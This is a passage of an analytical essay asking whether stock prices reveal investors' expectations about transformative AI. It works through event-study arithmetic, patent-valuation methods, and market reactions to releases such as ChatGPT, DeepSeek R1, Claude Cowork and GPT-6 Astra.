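Companies can also limit the profits their investors receive. Chow and colleagues pointed to OpenAI, which at the time capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. That example is out of date because in October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and held about a quarter of it after the change.

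The Windfall Clause is a proposal that AI developers promise to give away much of any profit that reaches an extraordinary size, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Limits like this on shareholders' gains weaken the link between share prices and AI timelines. A share might be worth $100 if AI remains an ordinary technology and $1,000 if it becomes transformative. If investors raise the probability of transformative AI from 10% to 20%, the share price rises from $190 to $280, or 47%. If a cap limits the share's value to $200 if AI becomes transformative, the same change in belief raises the price from $110 to $120, or 9%.

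Anthropic has no such cap, but it is also a public benefit corporation, and its outside shareholders have little power to demand profits. The seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. In September 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Someone buying the shares has to consider that the company might choose to develop AI more slowly than it could.

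### Listed and unlisted developers

Chow and his co-authors also objected to using share prices because the most important developers were not on the stock market. In 2023, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed. If investors expected transformative AI within a year, but only from OpenAI, no share index would include the company they expected to build it.

Some AI developers are now publicly traded, while others are still private. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, listed in June 2026. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents that month and published them on 26 October, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* reports. It filed an amended version on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but said that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier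 as a private company, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). In early December it was still private and hoped to list in 2027.

Investors could already buy a small piece of the private developers through larger companies. Google and Amazon each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic when it listed, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. But it is easy to overestimate how much such a stake adds to the larger company's value. In early 2023, Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and could reportedly receive at most $105 billion from it. Leaving aside any benefit to Microsoft's own products, the stake could not have been worth more than that, or about 6% of the company. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix estimated that it should add about $1 trillion, or 60%, by multiplying the $105 billion by ten because Microsoft's shares traded at about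 ten times its revenue. As another reader noted, that multiple applies to revenue that comes in every year, while the $105 billion was a total.

Private companies also have prices, because investors agree on a valuation whenever they put in money. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an online essay responding to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to infer investors' expectations from these valuations. When it was written, OpenAI was valued at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to sell nothing before superintelligence, at $32 billion. The essay suggests that investors gave all three similar odds of building transformative AI, and valued OpenAI more highly mainly because its chatbot might make it the next Google or Facebook. The gap could have other explanations, such as investors believing that OpenAI was more likely to succeed. Anthropic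 later took the lead in selling AI for coding and office work, and by May 2026 its valuation had passed OpenAI's. That fits the essay's view that investors were mostly pricing ordinary business prospects, though skill at coding might also bring a developer closer to transformative AI.

Private valuations also change only every few months, and pessimists have no easy way to bet against them. A public listing helps with both problems, but Anthropic's share price will take time to become useful. An event study needs a baseline of earlier trading, often months long, and Anthropic had traded for only about two weeks by early December. In that time the shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83, fell below it, and recovered to 45% above it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes one observer who attributed the early swings partly to "wildly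 different opinions" about the company's future profits. Many of the people who know most about its technology also can't sell freely yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of theirs, and the founders up to a year.

Even if every current AI developer were publicly traded, some of the companies that will gain most from AI might not exist yet. An investor in 1973 who understood exactly what computers would do could not have bought shares in Microsoft, which was founded in 1975.

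### Chipmakers

Another commenter on the same appendix, who had proposed tracking AI expectations through chip companies' shares, defended the idea. Most of the important chipmakers are listed, private rivals would find it hard to displace them, and they benefit from rising demand for computing whichever developer is ahead. The commenter also recommended comparing chip shares with the rest of the stock market. The comparison partly addresses the problem that faster growth raises the discount rate along with profits. The higher rate affects all shares, so chip shares should still rise relative to others if investors expect chipmakers to do especially well.

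So far chipmakers have captured much of the money spent on AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced models, reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion in August 2026, more than five times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia sells to nearly all the large developers, so its shareholders don't need to guess which one will win. Their returns still depend on continued spending by developers such as OpenAI, one of Nvidia's major customers.

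The division of profits between chipmakers and developers can also change. Chip shares weakened in autumn 2026, and Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor whom Moran quotes, thought investors might be moving from companies that supply computing to those that turn it into something valuable. If he is right, Nvidia's shares could fall while confidence in AI rises. Developers can also keep money that would otherwise go to Nvidia by designing their own AI chips, as Google already does.

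*Finance and AI Timelines* raises the more basic objection that Nvidia's high value depends on AI continuing to need chips but not learning to design them. This is because Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies, chiefly the Taiwanese firm TSMC, to make them. The essay concludes that Nvidia will be worthless once AI can do everything human engineers do, although even a superintelligent AI might need TSMC's factories.

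"Worthless" is probably too strong, because Nvidia also has software that its customers rely on and agreements for scarce manufacturing capacity, and it could use advanced AI to design better chips itself. But losing its design advantage would still matter a great deal to the share price, because so much of a share's value comes from payments expected in the distant future. If investors in the $100 share from the first section came to expect payments three times as large for ten years and then nothing, its price would rise by only about 13%. If the larger payments lasted only eight years, the price would fall by about 5%. So past a certain point, expecting transformative AI sooner could lower Nvidia's share price.

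This problem should affect the shares of firms that own factories less. If investors began to expect AI to take over chip design, TSMC's shares should rise relative to Nvidia's, and an observer could track the gap much as Alchian compared metal producers. But the gap also changes for other reasons. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so fear of a Chinese attack could hold down its shares even if investors were sure that its factories would keep their value longer than Nvidia's designs.

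## Why a single advance is hard to see in prices

Suppose Google's researchers announce a better way to train AI models, and investors understand at once how much it is worth to the world. The shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, may still barely move. Most of the benefit will go to customers, and investors had probably expected some advance of this kind. The rise in the company's market value should be roughly

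price change = (discounted gain in world product) × (captured share) × (part not already expected)

An observer then has to distinguish this change from ordinary daily movements in market value, which come to tens of billions of dollars for a company of Alphabet's size.

### A worked example

World product will be about $126 trillion in 2026, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). If the discount rate is three percentage points above the growth rate, the formula P = D/(r − g) gives all future world product a present value of 126/0.03, or about $4,200 trillion. An advance that permanently raised world product by 0.1% would be worth a thousandth of that, $4.2 trillion, if its benefits began at once. But new technologies take time to spread, and if the benefits began in ten years, the present value would fall by about 3% for each year of delay, to $3.1 trillion.

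This would be a big advance, since 0.1% of world product is now $126 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But if shareholders capture 2.2% of the value, Nordhaus's average, they get only $69 billion of the $3.1 trillion. If investors had put the chance of the advance at 80%, $55 billion of that was already in the share price, so the announcement adds only $14 billion.

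Alphabet was worth $4.4 trillion in April 2026 (Liedtke, 2026, *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings*). An advance worth $14 billion would add about 0.3% to that. Shares in large technology companies commonly have a daily standard deviation of about 2%, meaning they move by less than 2% in either direction on roughly two days in three. For Alphabet, 2% is $88 billion. If it announced such an advance, its shares would still have about a 44% chance of falling that day.

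How much of the news investors already expected is usually the hardest part to estimate. When Microsoft officially announced its investment in OpenAI in early 2023, its shares rose by about 1%, according to a commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues. The commenter noted that this was within normal daily variation and that investors had probably already expected the deal. Suppose the 1% was a real reaction. If the deal was a complete surprise, investors thought it was worth 1% of Microsoft. If they had been 80% sure of it, they thought it was worth 5%, which is close to the most that OpenAI could have paid out under the terms reported at the time.

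### How many advances a study would need

One way around the noise is to average over many announcements. If the shares move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over n announcements has a typical error of 2%/√n, called the standard error. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least two standard errors from zero before they treat it as more than luck. For an effect of 0.31%, this requires

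n = (2 × 2% / 0.31%)² ≈ 165

announcements, all as important as the first. Even then the study has only an even chance of succeeding, because bad luck will push the average below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs about 330.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | News for shareholders | Effect on the shares | Announcements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
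| None | $14 billion | 0.31% | 165 |
| Advance adds 1% to world product, not 0.1% | $137 billion | 3.1% | 2 |
| Captured share is 10%, not 2.2% | $62 billion | 1.4% | 8 |
| Investors expected none of it | $69 billion | 1.6% | 7 |
| r − g is 1%, not 3% | $50 billion | 1.1% | 12 |
| r − g is 5%, not 3% | $7 billion | 0.15% | 680 |
| Benefits begin in 30 years, not ten | $8 billion | 0.17% | 545 |
| Company is worth $440 billion, not $4.4 trillion | $14 billion | 3.1% | 2 |
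| Shares move 4% a day, not 2% | $14 billion | 0.31% | 660 |

The number of announcements depends on the square of the effect, so a tenfold error in any of the first three terms changes it a hundredfold. Company size matters just as much, which is partly why Alchian could learn something from the shares of a firm as small as Lithium Corp.

The argument has clear exceptions. If the advance came as a complete surprise and Alphabet kept 10% of the advance's value, the shares should rise by about 7%, more than three times their usual daily movement. A researcher could see that in a single day. If the shares stayed flat, the researcher could fairly conclude that investors didn't believe in the advance or didn't expect Alphabet to profit much from it.

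The example is too generous in other respects. It gives the whole captured share to Alphabet, though chipmakers and rival developers would probably take some of it. If Alphabet received only a quarter, a study would need about 2,600 announcements. News also leaks before an announcement, and investors may take a day or two to work out what the announcement means. Measuring over three days would catch more of the reaction but also include three days of unrelated news, which triples the number of announcements needed. Subtracting the movement of the wider market would help, but if that reduced the noise from 2% to 1.5% a day, the study in the original example would still need more than 90 announcements.

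Nvidia's share price has recently been far more volatile than 2% a day. On one Monday in November 2026 it rose by more than 30%, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value, after the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Now Second To Apple In The World’s Most Valued Companies*. The $1 trillion gain is about 70 times the value of the news in the example. Despite that gain, the company's value fell from $5.58 trillion on 1 October to $3.64 trillion on 3 December, as finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026) reports. Anyone studying how Nvidia's shares reacted to a technical advance that autumn would have had little chance of separating that reaction from the other price movements.

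### Finding small values in noisy prices

There are enough patents to try averaging over a very large number of events. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used share prices to estimate the value of 1.8 million American patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, so researchers know the day investors learned that each application had succeeded.

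A few patents were so valuable that their effect on the stock price was visible without statistics. Shares in Genex, a small biotechnology company, rose 67% more than the market in the three days after it received a patent on a type of engineered protein in August 1990. Amazon's shares rose 34% in two days in November 2001, after it patented a way of recommending products based on the contents of customers' shopping carts. Kogan and colleagues searched the news for other explanations and found no likely ones. Amazon's rise added $900 million to its value, which would be 0.02% of the value of a company worth $4.4 trillion.

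Most patents leave no such trace. Over the three days from the grant, the shares in the sample beat the market by 0.07% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.92%. By the calculation above, it would take about 12,500 independent grants just to show that the average is above zero. To put a value on each patent, Kogan and colleagues first divide the share's return, after subtracting the market's, into two parts:

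R = v + ε

Here v is the part due to the patent and ε the part due to everything else. Nobody can observe either part directly, but if patents contain news, shares should be slightly more volatile when a patent is granted than at other times, and the extra volatility shows how large v typically is. The researchers found that patent news accounts for about 1.45% of the variance of three-day returns. Detecting such a small increase in volatility would take more than 90,000 grants even if returns followed a normal distribution.

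The researchers then estimate v for each patent as the average v that would go with the observed return. They assume that ε follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that v follows the right-hand half of a much narrower one, so no patent can have a negative value. Because nearly all of the return is noise, the estimate changes little with the return. For a share with typical three-day noise of 3.9%, the patent's estimated contribution is 0.33% if the share fell by 10%, and 0.43% if it rose by 10%.

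The last step corrects for what investors already expected. If π is the probability they gave to the patent being granted and ξ is its full value to the company, the grant should raise the company's value by

ΔV = (1 − π) × ξ

This is the last term of the small-share calculation in another form. About 56% of patent applications succeeded between 1991 and 2001, so Kogan and colleagues assume that investors have already priced in 56% of a patent's value before it is granted. On that assumption, the grant moves the company's market value by only 44% of what the patent is worth, so Kogan and colleagues divide the change by 0.44 to estimate the full value. If a company receives several patents on the same day, each gets an equal part of the total. The median patent is worth an estimated $3.2 million in 1982 dollars.

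There are good reasons to doubt the general level of these values. A patent's estimated contribution averages 0.32% of the company's value, more than four times the 0.07% by which the shares beat the market. If unrelated news averages out to zero, the two figures should agree, so much of the estimated value seems to come from the assumed shape of the curve. Kogan and colleagues accept that their values look rather high. When they allowed a different centre for the patent curve, the median fell to $1.8 million. They also mention a survey in which inventors valued about 68% of European patents at less than €1 million.

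The ranking of patents by estimated value is more useful than the values themselves, but it mostly reflects company size. Kogan and colleagues compared their estimates with citations, the number of later patents that refer to each one. Across all companies, patents with more citations are clearly more valuable, but the link almost disappears among patents granted to the same company in the same year. Within that group, doubling one plus the number of citations (the one is added to include patents with none) goes with a value only about 0.3% higher. This remaining link does seem to be real. When the researchers gave the patents random grant dates within the same year and repeated the analysis 500 times, the results clustered around zero, far from the result with the actual dates. Share prices therefore contain some information about individual patents, but very little.

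*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method also pulls every estimate towards the average, so it undervalues the most valuable patents and overvalues the least valuable. If a researcher uses the values to compare two kinds of patent, such as those based on science and those that are not, the difference comes out too small. Arora and colleagues suggest comparing the raw share returns instead, which avoids this bias but is much noisier. They still consider the original values suitable for other purposes, such as testing whether more valuable patents go on to have different outcomes.

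Applying this method to AI would be difficult. Developers have released far fewer important models than the patent office has granted patents, and the releases differ enormously in importance. The method also assumes that the news is never bad for the company, but a disappointing model can lower its developer's share price, and a good one can lower its rivals'. Kogan and colleagues find that companies that fail to innovate grow more slowly when their industry is producing unusually valuable patents. Because their formula would assign a positive value to every release, even a disappointing one, its results could not show that AI advances are good for shareholders.

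### Superintelligence and the AlphaGo match

The small-share argument explains why prices might not visibly react to an advance that adds a fraction of a percent to world product. Superintelligence, meaning AI that does every economically useful task better than people, would be far larger. Tobias Baumann's undated essay *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* uses this difference in scale to argue against short AI timelines. Baumann starts from the claim that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. It would create value comparable to all of world product, then about $78 trillion a year. If the company that built it captured only 5% of that value, the company would be worth far more than any other, and even a 10% chance of this should multiply the share prices of leading AI companies.

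The figures support that step. With r − g at 3%, a permanent 5% share of world product starting in ten years has a present value of about $97 trillion, so a 10% chance of it is worth $9.7 trillion. Alphabet, which had owned the AI laboratory DeepMind since 2014, was worth $518 billion in early February 2016, according to 9to5Mac's *Alphabet has surpassed Apple to become the most valuable company*. If investors had held the beliefs in Baumann's example and expected Alphabet to be the winner, superintelligence alone should have made its shares worth about nineteen times that amount.

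Baumann saw no sign of this. Alphabet's share price had roughly doubled since the start of 2014, but so had the NASDAQ-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by 4–1. Fortune (2016) described the win as a major feat for AI, and some people took the match as evidence that superintelligence was near. Alphabet rose by about 4% around that time, compared with 2% for the NASDAQ, and Baumann argued that investors who shared this view would have reacted far more strongly.

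The two-point gap was worth about $10 billion. Dividing it by what superintelligence would be worth to Alphabet if it were certain gives the change in probability that would explain the gap. The result depends heavily on the share of superintelligence's value that Alphabet would capture. The table below also allows for noise. The match lasted five trading days, over which shares that move 2% a day typically move about 4.5%, so the true reaction could plausibly have been between −7% and +11%. The last column shows the highest probability of superintelligence that Alphabet's price could have reflected in early 2016, even if its search engine and all its other assets had been worth nothing.

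| Share of world product going to Alphabet's owners | Rise in probability that explains the 2-point gap | Largest rise that noise could hide | Highest probability the whole share price allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 points | 0.06 points | 0.5% |
| 2.2% | 0.02 points | 0.13 points | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 2.9 points | 27% |
| 0.01% | 5 points | 29 points | no limit |

With Baumann's 5% share, the AlphaGo evidence is strong. If the match had raised investors' probability of superintelligence by even one percentage point, Alphabet's value should have nearly tripled, which ordinary noise could not have hidden. With a 0.1% share, the same rise would have added about 4% to the price, less than the stock's typical movement over five days. The reaction doesn't measure AlphaGo's full effect on people's beliefs in either case, because some of the news was out six weeks before the match,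 when DeepMind announced in January that the program had beaten the European champion.

Several risks together could make the share of the value that Alphabet's owners can expect to capture far smaller than Baumann's figure. Baumann considered the objection that a government might take over, or that regulation might limit the company's profits, and replied that this lowers the expected value "by a bit, but not by orders of magnitude", since nobody can be confident that it will happen. That is a fair answer to any one such risk, but the effects of several multiply. Suppose all developers together keep 2.2% of the value, Alphabet has a one in five chance of being the winner, a government has a one in two chance of taking the profits, and superintelligence has a one in two chance of killing everyone. None of these guesses is extreme, yet the expected share going to Alphabet's owners is 0.022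 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.1%, which is about a fiftieth of Baumann's figure.

A 10% chance of superintelligence would then have added about $190 billion, or 37%, to Alphabet's value in 2016. Over three years, daily movements of 2% add up to a typical change of about 55%, so Alphabet's failure to beat the NASDAQ-100 doesn't rule out a gain of that size.

A different objection, from a commenter on Baumann's essay, is that if AI improves very quickly once it reaches a certain level, everyone may end up about equally well off whether or not they own Alphabet shares. Baumann replied that such a huge event would still cause some strong reaction if investors believed in it. How strong the reaction should be depends partly on the smoothing parameter σ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose superintelligence makes world product ten times larger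 than it would otherwise be and everyone's spending rises in proportion. A fixed share of world product is then ten times as much money. With σ at 1, each dollar is worth a tenth as much to the people who receive it, so the two effects cancel and the figures in the table don't change. With σ at 2, each dollar is worth a hundredth as much, so the prospect adds only a tenth as much to the share price as it does with σ at 1.

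With σ at 2 and a share of 5%, a 10% chance of superintelligence would still have been worth nearly twice Alphabet's market value. With σ still at 2 but a share of 0.1%, it would have added less than 4% to that value, and nobody could have found it in the share price. A σ of 2 may even be the more realistic case. Chow and his co-authors cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that, in practice, faster growth lowers share prices.

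A flat share price after one announcement is therefore weak evidence about what investors believe, unless the announcement was a surprise and the company stood to keep a large part of the gains. The absence of any large revaluation over several years is better evidence. In 2016, investors clearly did not expect both a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 5% share for Alphabet, unless they also thought that money would be worth very little afterwards. But they could have rejected the 5% and accepted the 10%, so Baumann's claim that the market confidently rejected early superintelligence goes too far. (Baumann went a step further and treated the market's opinion as strong evidence that superintelligence was not near, which also requires investors to have thought about the question properly.)

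Baumann also considered the possibility that AI shares had risen as much as the hypothesis implied, but dismissed it partly because every stock market news broadcast would then be discussing AI. That reason no longer holds, since AI is now a constant subject of financial news. Alphabet was worth $4.4 trillion in April 2026, more than eight times its value in early 2016. Baumann's original figures still imply a higher value. With world product at $126 trillion and σ at 1, a 10% chance of superintelligence in ten years and a 5% share for Alphabet would be worth about $16 trillion, more than three times the company's total value.

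Investors could also pay much more for AI companies without expecting superintelligence. Goldman Sachs estimated in November 2025 that the income American companies and other owners of capital will earn from generative AI has a present value of about $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported. The estimate assumes ordinary gains from the technology, and even its lower end exceeds Alphabet's market value.

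## How share prices have reacted to AI news

Since late 2022, a few AI releases and announcements have moved the share prices of whole groups of companies by 5%, 15% or more within days, far more than ordinary noise. Such a movement could mean that investors have changed their minds about which firms will profit from AI, how much computing customers will buy, or how soon AI will be transformative. Changed expectations about profits and computing can explain nearly all of the large movements so far.

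### ChatGPT and exposed workforces

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examines whether investors then paid more for companies whose employees do work that a chatbot could speed up.

To measure this, the researchers took 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of what people in each occupation do. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each task by whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The four categories were tasks where the tool could do this directly, only with extra software built around it, only with the ability to process images, or not at all. The researchers averaged the scores across each occupation's tasks, and then across the jobs at each company, which they identified from public staff profiles such as those on LinkedIn. White-collar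 occupations were rated 40% exposed, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service occupations. Among the largest American companies, IBM was the most exposed.

Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted companies into five groups by exposure, and calculated the return from buying the most exposed fifth and betting against the least exposed fifth. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, this "Artificial minus Human" portfolio gained 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. They found a similar gap between companies in the same industry, and it remained when they left out the technology sector. By the end of March 2023 the gain had passed 9%, helped by a second rise when OpenAI released GPT-4. The two-week gain is still 5% in the paper's latest revision, from January 2026.

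Investors apparently expected shareholders to keep some of the savings on labour. Companies with workforces exposed to AI later advertised fewer of the exposed jobs, and analysts raised their profit forecasts for these companies. Share prices rose more at companies with more data of their own, which rivals would find hard to copy. But in real estate, the more exposed companies did worse, possibly because investors expected new competitors to displace them.

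The main weakness of the result is that it rests on a single event, and other things happened in those two weeks. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest-rate rises would slow, and technology shares jumped. According to Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of the study, the daily gain falls from 0.45% to 0.35% when adjusted for five common patterns in share returns, such as the difference between large and small companies.

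*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies many AI releases and estimates each company's exposure from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use. The usage data cover 380 trillion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) and come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. After adjustment for common patterns in returns, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant.

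From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed companies did better by about 0.6% a week, or 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases. Investors therefore seem to learn about AI gradually as well as on release days, although part of the gap could be a reward for holding riskier shares. Borri and colleagues found gaps around releases, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around such dates.

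### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that a million tokens of R1's output cost $2.19, compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek's base model had reportedly cost about $5.6 million to train, excluding earlier research. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $79 million. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures.

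The main share price reaction to DeepSeek's R1 came a week after its release, once adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). An event study covering only the first two or three days after the release would have missed this fall.

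Investors seem to have concluded that if a leading model needed so little computing, developers would buy fewer chips. An index of chip companies fell 9%, and NBC DFW reported falls of at least 8.7% at Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which rely on Nvidia's chips for their data-centre businesses. Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose 1.9%, whereas a general loss of faith in AI would probably have hurt it too. R1 was, if anything, a sign that AI was advancing faster than people had thought, so anyone using Nvidia's share price to gauge AI timelines would have drawn the wrong conclusion that day.

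Some analysts thought investors had also drawn the wrong conclusion about chips. The investment firm Cantor recommended buying Nvidia after the fall and predicted that demand for computing would rise, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek's Rise*. The disagreement is about how much demand grows when prices fall. If new methods cut the computing needed for each task by 90%, developers need more chips only if customers run more than ten times as many tasks.

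Taboga estimates that weekly AI usage on OpenRouter rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. This growth fits Cantor's view, but it doesn't prove that the fall in share prices was a mistake. Investors had to price a range of possible outcomes, and Nvidia might have sold even more chips if AI had stayed expensive to run.

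Nvidia's share price also recovered. Judging by the figures for the fall, the company was worth about $3.5 trillion before it and $2.9 trillion after. On 1 October 2026, before the autumn fall described earlier, it was worth $5.58 trillion.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. But it cost $15 per million output tokens, so investors had little reason to think that AI needed less computing. The table shows how Taboga compares the two reactions.

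| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 moved similarly after both releases. The share prices of individual companies suggest that investors worried mainly about demand for chips in January 2025, and about competition between developers in July 2026. Kimi K3 had overtaken Zhipu's model as the best that anyone could download. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has many other businesses, hardly moved. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused all of these movements. Both releases came during an earnings season, and in July investors were already repricing chip shares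 and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI assistant for office work, on 12 January 2026, and added eleven plug-ins for legal, financial and other specialised work on 30 January. On 3 February, the S&P 500's software and services index fell by nearly 4%. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, fell 18% that day, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. By 4 February, six days of losses had erased about $830 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

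The sell-off continued through February. The Economist, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, observed that software shares had fallen by a third from their recent peak, while the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025. Investors expected AI to take customers from software companies but did not lower their valuation of American companies as a whole.

IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February. IBM had ranked first among large firms in the 2023 measure of workforce exposure to AI, and investors had treated such exposure as good news after ChatGPT. AI that can do office work lowers a company's wage bill, but it can also give customers less reason to buy the company's products. A measure of exposure therefore can't show whether a company's shares should rise or fall. That depends on which effect investors expect to be larger, and those expectations can change.

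The triggers look small beside the losses. The plug-ins extended a product that was already on sale, and one catalyst for the later selling was an online essay by Citrini Research, which described an imagined future in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and many established businesses. Perhaps investors were catching up with a risk they had neglected. In WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork's Debut* (2026), David Carruthers of the data firm Credit Benchmark says that the credit risk of software companies began rising in 2023, nearly two years before shareholders reacted. (Higher interest rates were also making debt harder to carry at the time, so AI may not have been the main cause.)

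The analyst Dan Ives, quoted by S&P Global, called the market's "doomsday scenario" for software "extremely overblown" because many customers would hesitate to risk their data by switching to AI. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially lower the valuations of companies with many white-collar staff. With responses weighted by confidence, 61% of the panel were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

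Software shares recovered a little in late February after Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the companies whose shares had fallen, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. The partnerships made it more likely that existing software companies would get part of the profits from AI, but did not make AI any less capable.

### Astra and the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. That Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). One common definition of AGI is AI that matches the mental versatility of a well-educated adult. On Tuesday 8 September, when American markets reopened after Labor Day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%.

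Investors probably learned little from the declaration itself. Roytburg notes that Huang had declared AGI twice before, and that critics pointed to a financial motive. Astra had also been out since Thursday. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought investors were reacting to Astra's quality, which put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. The companies that depend most on OpenAI, such as CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank, therefore gained. In Luria's view, Nvidia was so large and successful that traders sold it to raise money for other AI shares.

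CoreWeave's shares also rose by a larger percentage than the value of its assets, because the company has a lot of debt. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $80 billion, so its shares are worth $20 billion. If the assets gain 3%, or $3 billion, the shares rise by 15%. The same gain in assets would raise the shares of a company without debt by 3%.

OpenAI also published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Tuesday. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a large team of AI agents had solved it. The Straits Times' *S&P 500 falls as AI worries hit software makers* (2026) reports that oil prices hit a six-week high after attacks on Saudi energy facilities, and that traders saw a 60% chance of an interest-rate rise the following week. Intel's shares rose 9% after an analyst upgrade and a report that the company would raise its prices,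 according to dpa-AFX's *Dow mit schwachem Wochenauftakt*. Neither article mentions the Navier–Stokes result.

Event studies of Huang's declaration and of the Navier–Stokes proof would both use 8 September as the event date. With daily prices, both would find the same abnormal returns, and each could attribute them to its own event. Minute-by-minute prices, which helped Maloney and Mulherin trace the market's reaction to the Challenger disaster, might separate the two, but only if the researcher knew when traders learned of each piece of news. They would not help with Huang's post, which came out while the market was closed.

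Moving the date to Astra's release would not solve the problem. On 3 September, software shares rose after strong results from the data company Snowflake, and falling bond yields lifted the whole market (Venema 2026, *Dow Jumps 624 Points as Treasury Yields, Rate-Hike Odds Drop*). Averaging over many releases would remove the effect of unrelated news like this, but not the effect of other AI news if developers tend to publish impressive results soon after they launch a model.

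The following Monday, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warned about the dangers of rapid AI development and called for a slowdown. The figures for that day come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026).

| | 8 September, after Astra | 14 September, after the calls for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.58% | −0.48% |
| Nvidia | −2% | −3.4% |
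| Other chip shares | AMD, Arm and Broadcom rose by up to 5.9% | AMD and Broadcom each fell by more than 4% |
| Software shares | Salesforce, ServiceNow and Intuit fell | ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by 4% to 7.4% |

The S&P 500 fell by about half a percent on both days, even though one day followed a major AI advance and the other followed calls to slow AI down. But chip shares did better than software shares on one day and worse on the other. On 14 September the yield on ten-year government bonds also passed 5% for the first time since 2023, which could explain some of the fall in chip shares. Higher yields normally hurt software shares too, so AI better explains why those rose.

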